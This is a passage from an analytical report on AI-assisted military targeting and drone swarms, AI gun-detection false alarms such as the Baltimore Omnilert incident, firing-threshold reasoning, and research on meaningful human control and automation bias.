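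The software still influences which options the commander considers. Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers finds 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. If nobody is watching a feed, a vehicle in the other 30 per cent may go unnoticed. Ukraine is also preparing a chatbot called SPECTR, which commanders will test when planning attacks. A program that suggests which attack to make would influence commanders more than one that marks vehicles on video.

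Russia's nearest working equivalent, the Glaz/Groza system, developed around artillery. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how it works. A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks. The Glaz app works out the coordinates and sends them to a teammate's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the guns. A fire direction officer passes the result to the gun crew. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the point of impact and Groza corrects the aim. The process now takes a few minutes instead of hours. People choose the target, send the order and fire the guns.

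Svod is Russia's official attempt to build something closer to Delta. The defence minister announced it in August 2025, with trials due that autumn and wider use to follow. *Russian SVOD and Tactical C2 Integration*, from NATO's command and control centre (C2COE), describes it as a shared picture of surveillance feeds, maps and the state of each unit. CSIS could not tell whether it was a new system or a reworking of an earlier one that failed in the field. Russian military writers intend AI to advise commanders and leave the decision to them, though judging by the V2U, this limit doesn't apply to every drone.

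### Maven and Lattice

The American military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, covers the steps from finding a target to choosing a weapon. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* reported in March 2026 that every US regional command already used it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The user selects the target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons, for example by how soon each could strike. In one command, Maven drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, more than any officer could check.

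According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also identifies the unit best placed to attack and proposes munitions and a direction of approach. A commander then chooses by clicking on the screen. American forces used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran, where a strike that hit a school in Minab drew attention to how well people check such proposals. Maven doesn't fly the drones. Bondar and Mande say its designers built it for intelligence and targeting, and it can't direct thousands of drones in real time or keep them out of one another's way.

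Anduril's Lattice software connects the company's Altius drones so that they can recognise and track targets and hunt as a group. The company advertises that a single operator can control a whole team of them. The operator reportedly still approves each attack, but the approval setting matters more when one person controls so many drones, because an army could remove human approval for the whole team by switching it off once in the shared software.

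### Spoken orders for a swarm

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software it calls the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) says the software should turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch-control orders into actions by a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the sponsoring groups, called the human "the ethical decision maker" and said this person must always understand what the system is doing and why.

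One of the sample orders shows how hard that may be. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports an order for the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Trained sailors would know from their rules of engagement what counts as a threat and what to do about one, but the order doesn't specify whether a fishing boat that turns towards the line is a threat, or whether a drone should then report it, follow it or fire. If the software's settings make the drone fire, the officer has authorised force against a boat that may not have appeared yet, and the software selects the boat.

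The contest rules also require the software to keep working when the radio link fails and to show operators which vehicles they can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". Otherwise, a supervisor could watch a veto window count down without knowing that a veto would not reach the vehicle.

Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the later stages of the contest go from sharing information about targets to "launch to termination". One winning bid included OpenAI's technology, but only to turn commanders' words into digital instructions, with no role in flying the swarm or in targeting authority. Some defence officials also told Manson that they wanted generative AI to translate orders, not to control the drones. The Line Bravo order suggests that translation and control are harder to separate than this, because a program can't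 turn a vague order into exact instructions without deciding what it means.

A related test on 8 January used one leader drone and three attack drones against three simulated tanks. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says the leader drone will identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software ran the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a person had designated the targets and left the details to the software. If Auterion is right, the test showed that the software could coordinate the drones, but not that it could select targets.

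The contest was supposed to take six months. In November, ten months after the launch, Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relayed a Pentagon announcement that the programme had advanced and that results would be public when it finished. By then the Pentagon had also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). There is still no public information on whether the spoken-order software works well enough for combat.

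### Is the software a weapon?

Bondar and Mande think that the software commanding drones should count as an autonomous weapon, though people usually picture one as a drone that hunts by itself. The American definition depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets by itself, not on what it is made of. They argue that orchestration software can select targets, that it engages them through the drones it commands, and that it will soon do both without a person's approval. They conclude that the definition, which the Pentagon is revising, should cover any "agent" that can do this, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as the software commanding one.

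Suppose a program picks out a truck in a video and sends its coordinates to an armed drone, which flies to whatever coordinates it receives. The drone doesn't select anything, so it seems no more autonomous than an artillery shell. The program has no warhead, so it doesn't look like a weapon. A reviewer who examined them separately could approve both, even though together they kill the driver without anyone having chosen that truck.

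The existing definition of a weapon system might already cover both a drone and the software that directs it. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms includes "all related equipment" in a weapon system, but reviewers could disagree about whether that covers software, especially if the army had bought the drone and the software from different companies years apart. An explicit rule would prevent that disagreement.

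There is less evidence that software already makes the lethal decision. As users and analysts describe Delta, Glaz/Groza and Maven, a person selects the target and a person orders the attack. Bondar and Mande mostly describe a future change, writing that software "will soon" act without a human in the loop. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises them as saying that software is "already selecting and engaging", which goes beyond the evidence from these systems. Their forecast is reasonable. The last stage of the Pentagon's contest is "launch to termination", and Janes, a defence publisher, understands that some European militaries are ahead of others in automatically linking a sensor to a weapon and carrying out a strike.

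Critics can object that a planning tool is not a weapon if a human must approve its proposals. The proposed definition largely allows for this, since it keeps the condition that the system acts "without further intervention by a human operator". But the definition also uses the word "capable", and if an administrator can switch off the approval setting, the software is capable of acting alone even while a person approves every strike. The same question arises with an Altius drone. Counting capability would at least make an army test the software before anyone changed the setting.

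A more serious problem is the proposal's breadth. Bondar and Mande add that it would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is much broader than their own definition. It would include Groza, which never selects a target but whose calculations lead to shells landing on people. It might also include a program that schedules ammunition trucks. Reviewers would then have to treat much of an army's ordinary command software as weaponry, perhaps reviewing it again for each update, and would have less time for the few programs that can start an attack.

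A narrower rule would avoid most of this. It would count software as part of an autonomous weapon only if the software can choose a target and send an attack order that a drone will carry out with no person in between. The rule would exclude Groza, and also Maven when a commander picks both the target and the weapon. It would cover an orchestrator that responded to one spoken order with a series of strikes on targets it had found itself.

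That rule would not cover a planning tool that steers people towards bad decisions while they formally approve each one. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* argues for wider rules on how such tools change human judgement, and those rules need not call the tools weapons. Just Security favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over overhauling them, but it also expects that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected machines than in any single weapon. Its disagreement with Bondar and Mande is therefore mostly about how to write the rule.

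### When an approved formation scatters

American policy lists "a particular formation of enemy tanks" among the groups of targets that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security describes a case in which a reconnaissance aircraft finds such a formation and an operator approves an attack by a swarm of drones. When the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have split up to find cover. The policy's present wording does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

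Ten enemy tanks travelling across country at 20 kilometres an hour could each be almost seven kilometres from their starting point after 20 minutes, somewhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. The same area might contain tanks from another enemy unit, burnt-out wrecks or even friendly tanks. Image recognition may identify a tank, but it will rarely show that it is one of the original ten.

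The answer depends on what the operator selected. If the operator selected ten particular vehicles, the drones may attack only those that a person or sensor has followed since the approval. If the operator selected a group in a certain place, the selection expired when the group broke up. If the operator gave only a description, such as "enemy tanks around here", the drones choose the individual targets and the weapon is autonomous, whatever its label. The policy's use of "particular" favours the first reading, and Just Security suggests that a category like "any armored vehicle" may be too broad. But the policy doesn't state how tightly an operator has to define a group.

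Orchestration software can hide the fact that a program chose the target. Suppose each drone attacks only the one tank that the program assigns to it. A reviewer who looked at a single drone would find a weapon with a specific target and no freedom to choose another. But the program would have made the choice earlier, when it found a tank six kilometres from the original formation and added it to the list. This hypothetical case supports Bondar and Mande better than anything Delta or Maven does today.

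An army could preserve the operator's choice of targets by leaving a reconnaissance drone over the formation. If the drone kept three of the ten tanks in view, the approval would still cover those three, but the software would have to send new pictures of any others and request approval again. If the link were jammed, the swarm would have to let the other seven go, and those tanks might kill someone the next day. A commander who won't accept that could instead check for civilians and friendly forces, then approve attacks on any tank in a marked valley for the next half hour. That order might be lawful, but the software would choose each tank, so the army would need to have tested and approved the swarm as an autonomous weapon beforehand.

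## Errors in machine threat recognition and the choice of when to fire

A commander who approves attacks on any tank in a valley relies on software to tell tanks from everything else there, as a school that connects its cameras to a drone team relies on it to tell guns from phones. The share of alerts that are correct depends on the software and on how rare real tanks or guns are in front of the camera. How sure anyone should be before using force depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

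### What a sensor can establish

A camera with recognition software can often detect that someone is holding a gun-shaped object. Other programs estimate where a person's limbs are and label the posture, for example as two arms stretched out in front of the chest. Software can also estimate roughly where a bang came from, using recordings from several microphones.

Software gets even these physical facts wrong. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists some of the reasons: guns look small, footage is poor, lighting changes and many other objects look similar. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (Rastogi, 2025) proposes reducing such errors by analyzing the person's pose as well as the object, since people usually stand differently when aiming a pistol than when reading a phone.

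Neither the object a person carries nor their posture shows what they mean to do. In much of the United States, an adult may lawfully carry a gun in the street. Raised arms can mean surrender, a wave to a friend or the start of a throw. A wounded soldier who wants to surrender may be unable to raise his arms.

Better cameras would only partly help, because intent is hard to put into training data. People can label a picture "gun" or "no gun" by looking at it, but to label it "about to attack" they need to know what the person did next, and recordings of real attacks are scarce. Actors can stage attacks, but a program trained on those recordings may learn how actors behave. Even for guns alone, Rastogi's early data collection looked at a database of firearms in films and at AI-generated images. Context can make a guess about intent much more accurate, for instance when a man with a rifle appears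 seconds after shots, but an officer running towards the gunfire fits that pattern too.

Some military tests don't measure whether software can tell soldiers from civilians, let alone judge intent. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) sorted everything into "person" and "vehicle", with civilian cars and buses in the same class as tanks, so that it could test programs trained on civilian pictures. A program could therefore get a perfect score without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

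### Rare guns and false alarms

A false positive is an alert when there is no real threat, and a false negative is a real threat that the system misses. The base rate is the share of real threats among everything the system examines.

Suppose cameras record 1,000,000 instances of a person walking past, and in ten of them the person is holding a real gun. If the software detects 95 per cent of guns and raises a false alarm in one in 10,000 of the other instances, it will on average find 9.5 of the ten guns and raise about 100 false alarms. About 9 per cent of its alerts will be correct.

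If b is the base rate, d the share of guns detected and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). Raising d from 95 to 100 per cent barely changes this share. Cutting f to a tenth of its value raises it to about 49 per cent. Moving the same cameras and software to a place where one person in a hundred is holding a gun instead raises it to 99 per cent. The base rate in a seller's demonstration, where an employee walks about with a replica pistol, is much closer to one in a hundred than to the rate on an ordinary school day.

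Accuracy is a poor measure when guns are this rare. A program that never raised an alert would miss every gun but still be 99.999 per cent accurate, because it would be right on 999,990 of the million passes.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with 94.3 per cent precision (the share of its detections that were right) and 90.2 per cent recall (the share of weapons it found). But only 444 of the 2,191 test images had no weapon. A single false alarm among those 444 would be a rate of about 0.225 per cent. At that rate, a million passes with ten guns among them would produce about 2,250 false alarms and nine correct alerts. In use, the detector also requires several video frames to agree, which should remove many false alarms, but 444 images are still far too few to show a rate as low as 0.01 per cent. Showing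 that with the usual 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 gun-free passes in a row without a false alarm.

### Tests outside the laboratory

In the summer of 2024, New York police tried walk-through scanners from the American company Evolv at 20 subway stations. Newsday reported 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29 per cent. At that rate, a million riders would set off nearly 43,000 false alarms. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reported that the scanners also detected 12 knives, though police declined to say whether these were illegal. About 9 per cent of the alerts therefore found a knife, legal or not. This share matches the worked example only by coincidence, since knives were far more common on the subway than guns are in the example, and false alarms were about 400 times as frequent as in the example. The trial can't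 show how many weapons the scanners missed, because police did not report how many riders were carrying one. Evolv did not answer Newsday's inquiries.

Testing gun-detection software with known weapons can show what it misses. In August 2022 a Californian school district, EUSD, had armed officers walk past cameras running software from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* records no detections from one car-park camera, although an officer had held up a weapon well within the advertised range. A second camera made two detections, both after the early-morning gloom had lifted, although an officer walked about with a rifle for much longer. Indoor cameras did better but still detected less than the testers expected. The district did not count how many chances each camera had to detect a weapon, so the test gives no detection rate, and the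 software may have improved since. The test does show that a camera's position and the light can determine whether the same software works.

Hidden weapons are harder for sensors to detect. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried a CurvePoint system that detects weapons by measuring how bodies and bags disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95 per cent accuracy, but its superintendent said the result was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges". But binders and bottles are common in schools, so a detector used there has to be able to tell them from weapons.

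In the best-known outside check of gunshot detection, Chicago's inspector general found in 2021 that about 9 per cent of police responses to alerts from the ShotSpotter microphone network turned up evidence of a gun crime. Someone may fire and leave before police arrive, so the remaining alerts were not necessarily false alarms. The company answered that the finding did not reflect on its accuracy, which it put at 97 per cent. Both figures could be roughly right, because the company's figure concerns what the microphones picked up rather than what police found.

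Military recognition software can also fail when targets look different from those in its training pictures. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage and tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged ones. Its performance dropped substantially, even though most pictures were close-ups in which a person could see the vehicle clearly. It mainly struggled to tell similar types apart once branches or nets hid the details. The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures. On a standard 100-point detection score, this recovered 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but only 4.4 for multi-spectral camouflage, which also hides a vehicle from sensors other than ordinary cameras. An army can therefore repair much of this weakness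 if it knows about it, at least for the more common kinds of camouflage.

Finding the weaknesses is slow because testers still look through misclassified pictures by hand for a pattern, such as errors in snow, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to speed this up with a model that links images to words. It found faults that they had deliberately added to civilian pictures. It grouped military pictures by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped, so a tester would still have to do much of the sorting.

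Buyers often can't check any of this themselves. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, complains that the public lacks complete error rates for gun detectors and says Evolv refused to let IPVM, a company that tests security equipment, buy a scanner. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, argues in *World-Class Gun Detection Is Not a Checkbox* that accuracy in difficult conditions matters more than impressive demonstrations. That is the right standard, but an advertisement with one well-chosen picture of a hard-to-see gun does not meet it. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district where AI detection identified six real firearms. Those successes are evidence too, but to judge the system, a buyer would also need the number of false alarms and missed guns over the same period.

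### The Baltimore County alert

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software misidentified a packet of Doritos as a gun and raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old, was holding the packet while waiting with three friends for a ride home from football practice. No robot was involved, but the public record gives an unusually clear account of how an alert can lead to force.

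*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) summarises the students' lawsuit, according to which the software gave a 90 per cent probability that a firearm was present. Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

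According to the complaint described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers then ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

People had therefore corrected the software's mistake 17 minutes before police acted on it. According to the Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, 15 people received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, then paused and enlarged the video, which could hide the cancellation on a phone. The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds.

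The software had produced a probability, but by the time the alert reached the officers, it had become a report of a person with a weapon. WMAR-2 News reports that several of the officers later looked at the picture and concluded that the object looked more like a bag. Automation bias may have affected the people who had seen the picture earlier and still passed it on. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that dispatchers check whether an alert is still active before sending officers, and tell the officers that it came from an AI system. Both steps would take little effort and would address what went wrong here.

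Omnilert expressed regret but told CNN that "the process functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). That description fits the district's reviewers, who caught the error within two minutes, better than the company's own staff, who had let it through. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it (Security Sales & Integration, *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*). The inspector general put more weight on the position and angle of Allen's hand, so adding posture to object recognition, as Rastogi suggests, can mislead as well as help.

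The police called their response appropriate and proportional to the information they had. The inspector general found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software doesn't consider race. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about some groups than others, so determining whether the alert was biased would require comparing false-alarm rates across racial groups, though that comparison wouldn't answer his question about the principal.

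People monitoring the system for Omnilert removed 96 per cent of what the software flagged, according to the county's figures, and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they forwarded over two years required anyone to notify the police. If the software flagged 10,000 objects, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would need police. The lawsuit describes more than 99 per cent of alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The AI Incident Database lists another reported false alert from Omnilert's system, at Parkville High. These figures don't include missed guns. A student wounded in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to detect the gunman's pistol, a claim no court has yet decided.

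An armed drone would have left less time to correct the mistake. The district's reviewers needed up to two minutes to cancel the alert, while the Florida school drones are supposed to reach a gunman in 15 seconds. If a similar drone had launched on this alert, it would probably have reached the picnic tables before anyone cancelled, and the boys' safety would have depended on the pilot recognising that the object was a crisp packet.

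### How sure to be before using force

A simple calculation shows how the weapon affects the firing threshold, the level of confidence at which force becomes worth using. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, c the harm from using force on a harmless person, and m the harm from failing to use it against a real threat. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to m, so any common unit will do.

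If the operator uses force, the expected loss is (1 − p)c, because the operator is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the operator holds back, the expected loss is pm. Force is worth using when (1 − p)c is less than pm, which rearranges to p > c/(c + m).

Suppose the harm from failing to stop a real attack, m, is 100. If the only weapon is a gun and the harm from wrongly shooting someone is also 100, the threshold for firing is 100/200, or 50 per cent. If the weapon is pepper spray and the harm from wrongly spraying someone is 5, the threshold falls to 5/105, or about 5 per cent. The milder weapon therefore justifies acting on much weaker evidence.

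In the camera example, about 9 per cent of alerts were right. Under the formula, that is far too low to justify firing a gun but high enough to justify using spray, so a drone would spray everyone the software flagged. It would spray about 100 harmless people, causing 500 units of harm, and stop 9.5 threats, preventing 950 units of harm.

Those calculations assume that spray always works. If it stops a real attacker only with probability e, holding back when the threat is real does only em more expected harm than spraying, and the threshold becomes c/(c + em). If e is one half, the threshold rises from about 5 to about 9.1 per cent, just above the 8.7 per cent of alerts that are correct. Spraying on every alert would then do 500 units of harm and prevent only 475. If e is one fifth, the threshold is 20 per cent. So a manufacturer's claim that pepper gel disables a gunman affects how readily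 a pilot should use it, as well as whether a school should buy it.

The value of p needs at least as much care. It is the probability of a threat, and a person with a gun isn't always a threat. If nine of the ten people with guns in the example were police officers, only about 0.9 per cent of alerts would concern an attacker, and spraying on the alert alone would fail even the lower threshold. An operator also can't read p directly from the screen, because a score of 90 per cent is a probability only if nine in ten alerts with that score turn out to be real. At Kenwood, the software's reported 90 per cent would have passed the threshold for firing a gun. But in the county's record, under 1 per cent of forwarded alerts needed police, which would not have justified even spray.

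### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares using force now with not using it at all, but an operator can often wait and look again. Waiting two more seconds may lead to deaths if someone is already shooting, but it adds almost no risk when four boys are sitting at a picnic table. In that case, a second look may move a 9 per cent estimate close to 0 or 100 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that preventing enough harm can justify a wrongful use of force. Most people think an innocent student has a right not to be sprayed, even if spraying 109 people would probably stop nine gunmen. The Lawyers' Committee makes a related argument that police need grounds for suspecting each person they detain, and that an AI alert alone should not be enough. A defender of the calculation could weight rights violations heavily in c, but the result would then depend mostly on a number that nobody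 knows how to measure.

Even the ordinary harms are easy to underestimate. Nobody shot Allen, and the police described the incident as safely resolved, but the Baltimore Banner reported a month later that he was in therapy and avoided the benches where it happened. An agency that counted only physical injuries would set c too low, which would make the threshold too low as well.

False alarms add up when people pass a camera repeatedly. If 1,000 pupils at a school each pass a camera ten times a day, they make a million passes in 100 school days. At the false-alarm rate in the example, that means about one false alarm a day. Some pupils may trigger more of them than others, since one who carries a dark umbrella or a trumpet mouthpiece in one hand could set off the software repeatedly.

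People also react to the cameras and the spray. If a drone sprays someone by mistake and that person panics and runs at armed officers, the error can do much more harm than the spray alone. A real attacker who knows about the cameras can keep his gun in a bag until the last moment, which lowers the share of guns that the software detects. Spray that fails to stop him may also make him start shooting sooner.

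Subject to those limits, the formula predicts that people with a milder weapon will use it on weaker evidence, and that a larger share of the people they use it on will be harmless. This would happen even without any calculation if operators felt that a mistaken burst of pepper spray mattered less than a mistaken bullet. But the prediction is not an empirical finding, and a police force could prevent the effect by requiring the same confidence for both weapons. Counting how often police use force would test only part of the prediction. A direct test would compare similar calls with and without an armed robot, and record what the operator believed when firing and whether the person was actually a threat.

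## Whether the person who approves the force really decides

In most armed systems, a person applies the firing threshold by looking at what the software has found and saying yes or no. Omnilert's monitoring staff removed nearly everything the software flagged but forwarded the crisp packet, so a human check can help overall and still fail in a case that matters.

### What real approval needs

Suppose a police drone is hovering over a loading bay at night. Its software labels an object in a man's hands "rifle" and prompts an operator to approve firing pepper balls. To really decide, she needs enough time to look properly and perhaps consult a colleague, which a veto window of a few seconds rarely allows. She also needs information that did not come through the software. If she sees only the cropped, labelled picture, she is checking the program's conclusion against evidence the program selected.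 A call to the warehouse could give her independent information, such as that a plumber is due.

The operator's refusal also has to stop the drone. If the request then goes to another operator who approves it, she has only given an opinion. Refusing must not put her at a disadvantage either. A police force that investigates every refusal but no approvals, or ranks its operators by speed, will teach them to approve, even if its manual says to use their own judgement.

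A person can have a legal duty to approve force but little influence over whether it happens. Measuring that influence requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if a program had approved every request. An operator who approves 200 requests out of 200 may have received 200 good requests, or may not be checking them. To find out which, a supervisor could include some requests known to be wrong and count how many the operator refuses. An operator who approves those too has almost no influence, but will probably still take the blame for a bad shot.

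### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Armies often required only that an operator be somewhere "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains why critics found this too loose: the operator may know little, have little time and see the information in a form that favours one answer. (American policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".)

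In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control, starting from philosophical work on free will and responsibility. Their account has two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and changes when those reasons require it. It meets the tracing condition if its results lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

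*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as how well a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' moral reasons and goals, so a system can have more or less of it. This differs from the ordinary idea of control, in which a person pushes a lever and the machine moves.

Suppose an officer approves one target a minute for a commander who wants to destroy military buildings and spare civilian ones. If an army barracks becomes a clinic, a system that tracks the commander's reasons will drop it from the list. A system that relies on an old database will keep proposing it, and the officer won't prevent the strike unless she can find out about the clinic within her minute. If she can't, the system fails the tracking condition even though a person approved every strike.

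Tracing is harder to judge because the officer may understand the software well in general but know almost nothing about this building. Responsibility might instead trace to the commander who set the pace, if the commander knew how old the records were and what a one-minute review could catch. But if the commander assumed the officer was checking, and the officer assumed the analysts had checked, nobody had the understanding the account requires.

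Under this account, people can also have control when nobody approves individual shots. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, in waters the crew has cleared of other traffic, may follow the captain's reasons closely. That will bother people who think a human should approve each use of force, though it seems right for missiles. A more serious difficulty is that people have several reasons at once. The commander in the example wants speed as well as care, and a system that produces a target every minute tracks the desire for speed very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions help identify what has gone wrong in such a case, but they don't provide a maximum number of targets an hour, which depends on how people behave when a machine advises them.

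### Experiments with bad advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight aerial pictures for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own opinion, the participant answered again, and finally the participant fired a missile or withdrew. The robot's opinion was random, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds, regardless of the right answer.

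The first experiment used 135 people at a university, and the second used 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. How humanlike the robot was made little difference. In the second experiment, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box. This matters because military software looks much more like the text box. Although the robot's agreement meant nothing, participants who heard that it agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

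A person can be right to change their answer when a robot disagrees. Suppose the person's first answer is right with probability a and the robot's with probability r. If there are two possible answers, the errors are independent and the two disagree, the person is right with probability a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r). This is above one half only when a is greater than r, so the person should switch exactly when the robot is the better judge. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Switching was sensible given that belief, but they had no good evidence for it, because the robot had told them it could make mistakes and nobody told them how either of them was scoring. Real operators can lack the same evidence if they never learn who was in the building.

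In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice said to come from either an AI program or a human analyst, whose testing was described as either extensive or still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random.

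Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This is far below Holbrook and colleagues' rates, partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the respondent. Random advice differs from a respondent's answer about half the time, so the rate after a disagreement may have been nearly twice as high. Switching was most common among people who knew a little about AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that their chance of switching on AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Their measure counts switches to the right answer as well as the wrong one, so it shows reliance on advice more than automation bias.

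*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a newer study, separates the two. It gave the aeroplane task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

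Kahn and her co-authors also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This comparison is shaky because the number of trials suggests that the rejections include everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already correct. A cadet who correctly said "enemy", got the same answer from the program and kept it would then count as rejecting the advice. This problem affects the finding on wrong advice less.

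### From students to trained operators

None of these participants was an experienced operator. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful. They recommend that later studies use soldiers, police or medical staff. The cadets were closer to real operators, but most had never commanded anyone in combat. They were volunteers from an international relations course who received a little extra credit for taking part.

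Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets also knew more about AI, and in the practice rounds they got 77 per cent of the aeroplanes right, against the public's 52 per cent. The comparison adjusts for some of this, but it can't adjust for every difference between people who choose an army career and people who don't. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets.

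Experience could make operators worse as well as better. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a program that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 good proposals in a row has reason to trust the next one and has probably stopped checking carefully, an effect that a ten-round survey can't reproduce.

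*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants often questioned whether a computer understood morality, and none of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. This is only partly reassuring, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. People who resist a machine's advice on a moral question may also still trust it to identify a shape as a truck.

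The experiments' results may differ largely because of whether participants could check the advice. In the easier aeroplane rounds, they could still compare the evidence with the guide, and they mostly resisted wrong advice. In the drone experiments, the symbol had disappeared, so they had only a fading memory of it to weigh against the machine's confident advice. The tasks and samples differ too much to be sure, but an army shouldn't expect training alone to stop an officer from accepting a wrong proposal when there is nothing to check it against.

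### Patriot crews in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The Tornado's identification transponder had not responded to the battery's signal. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

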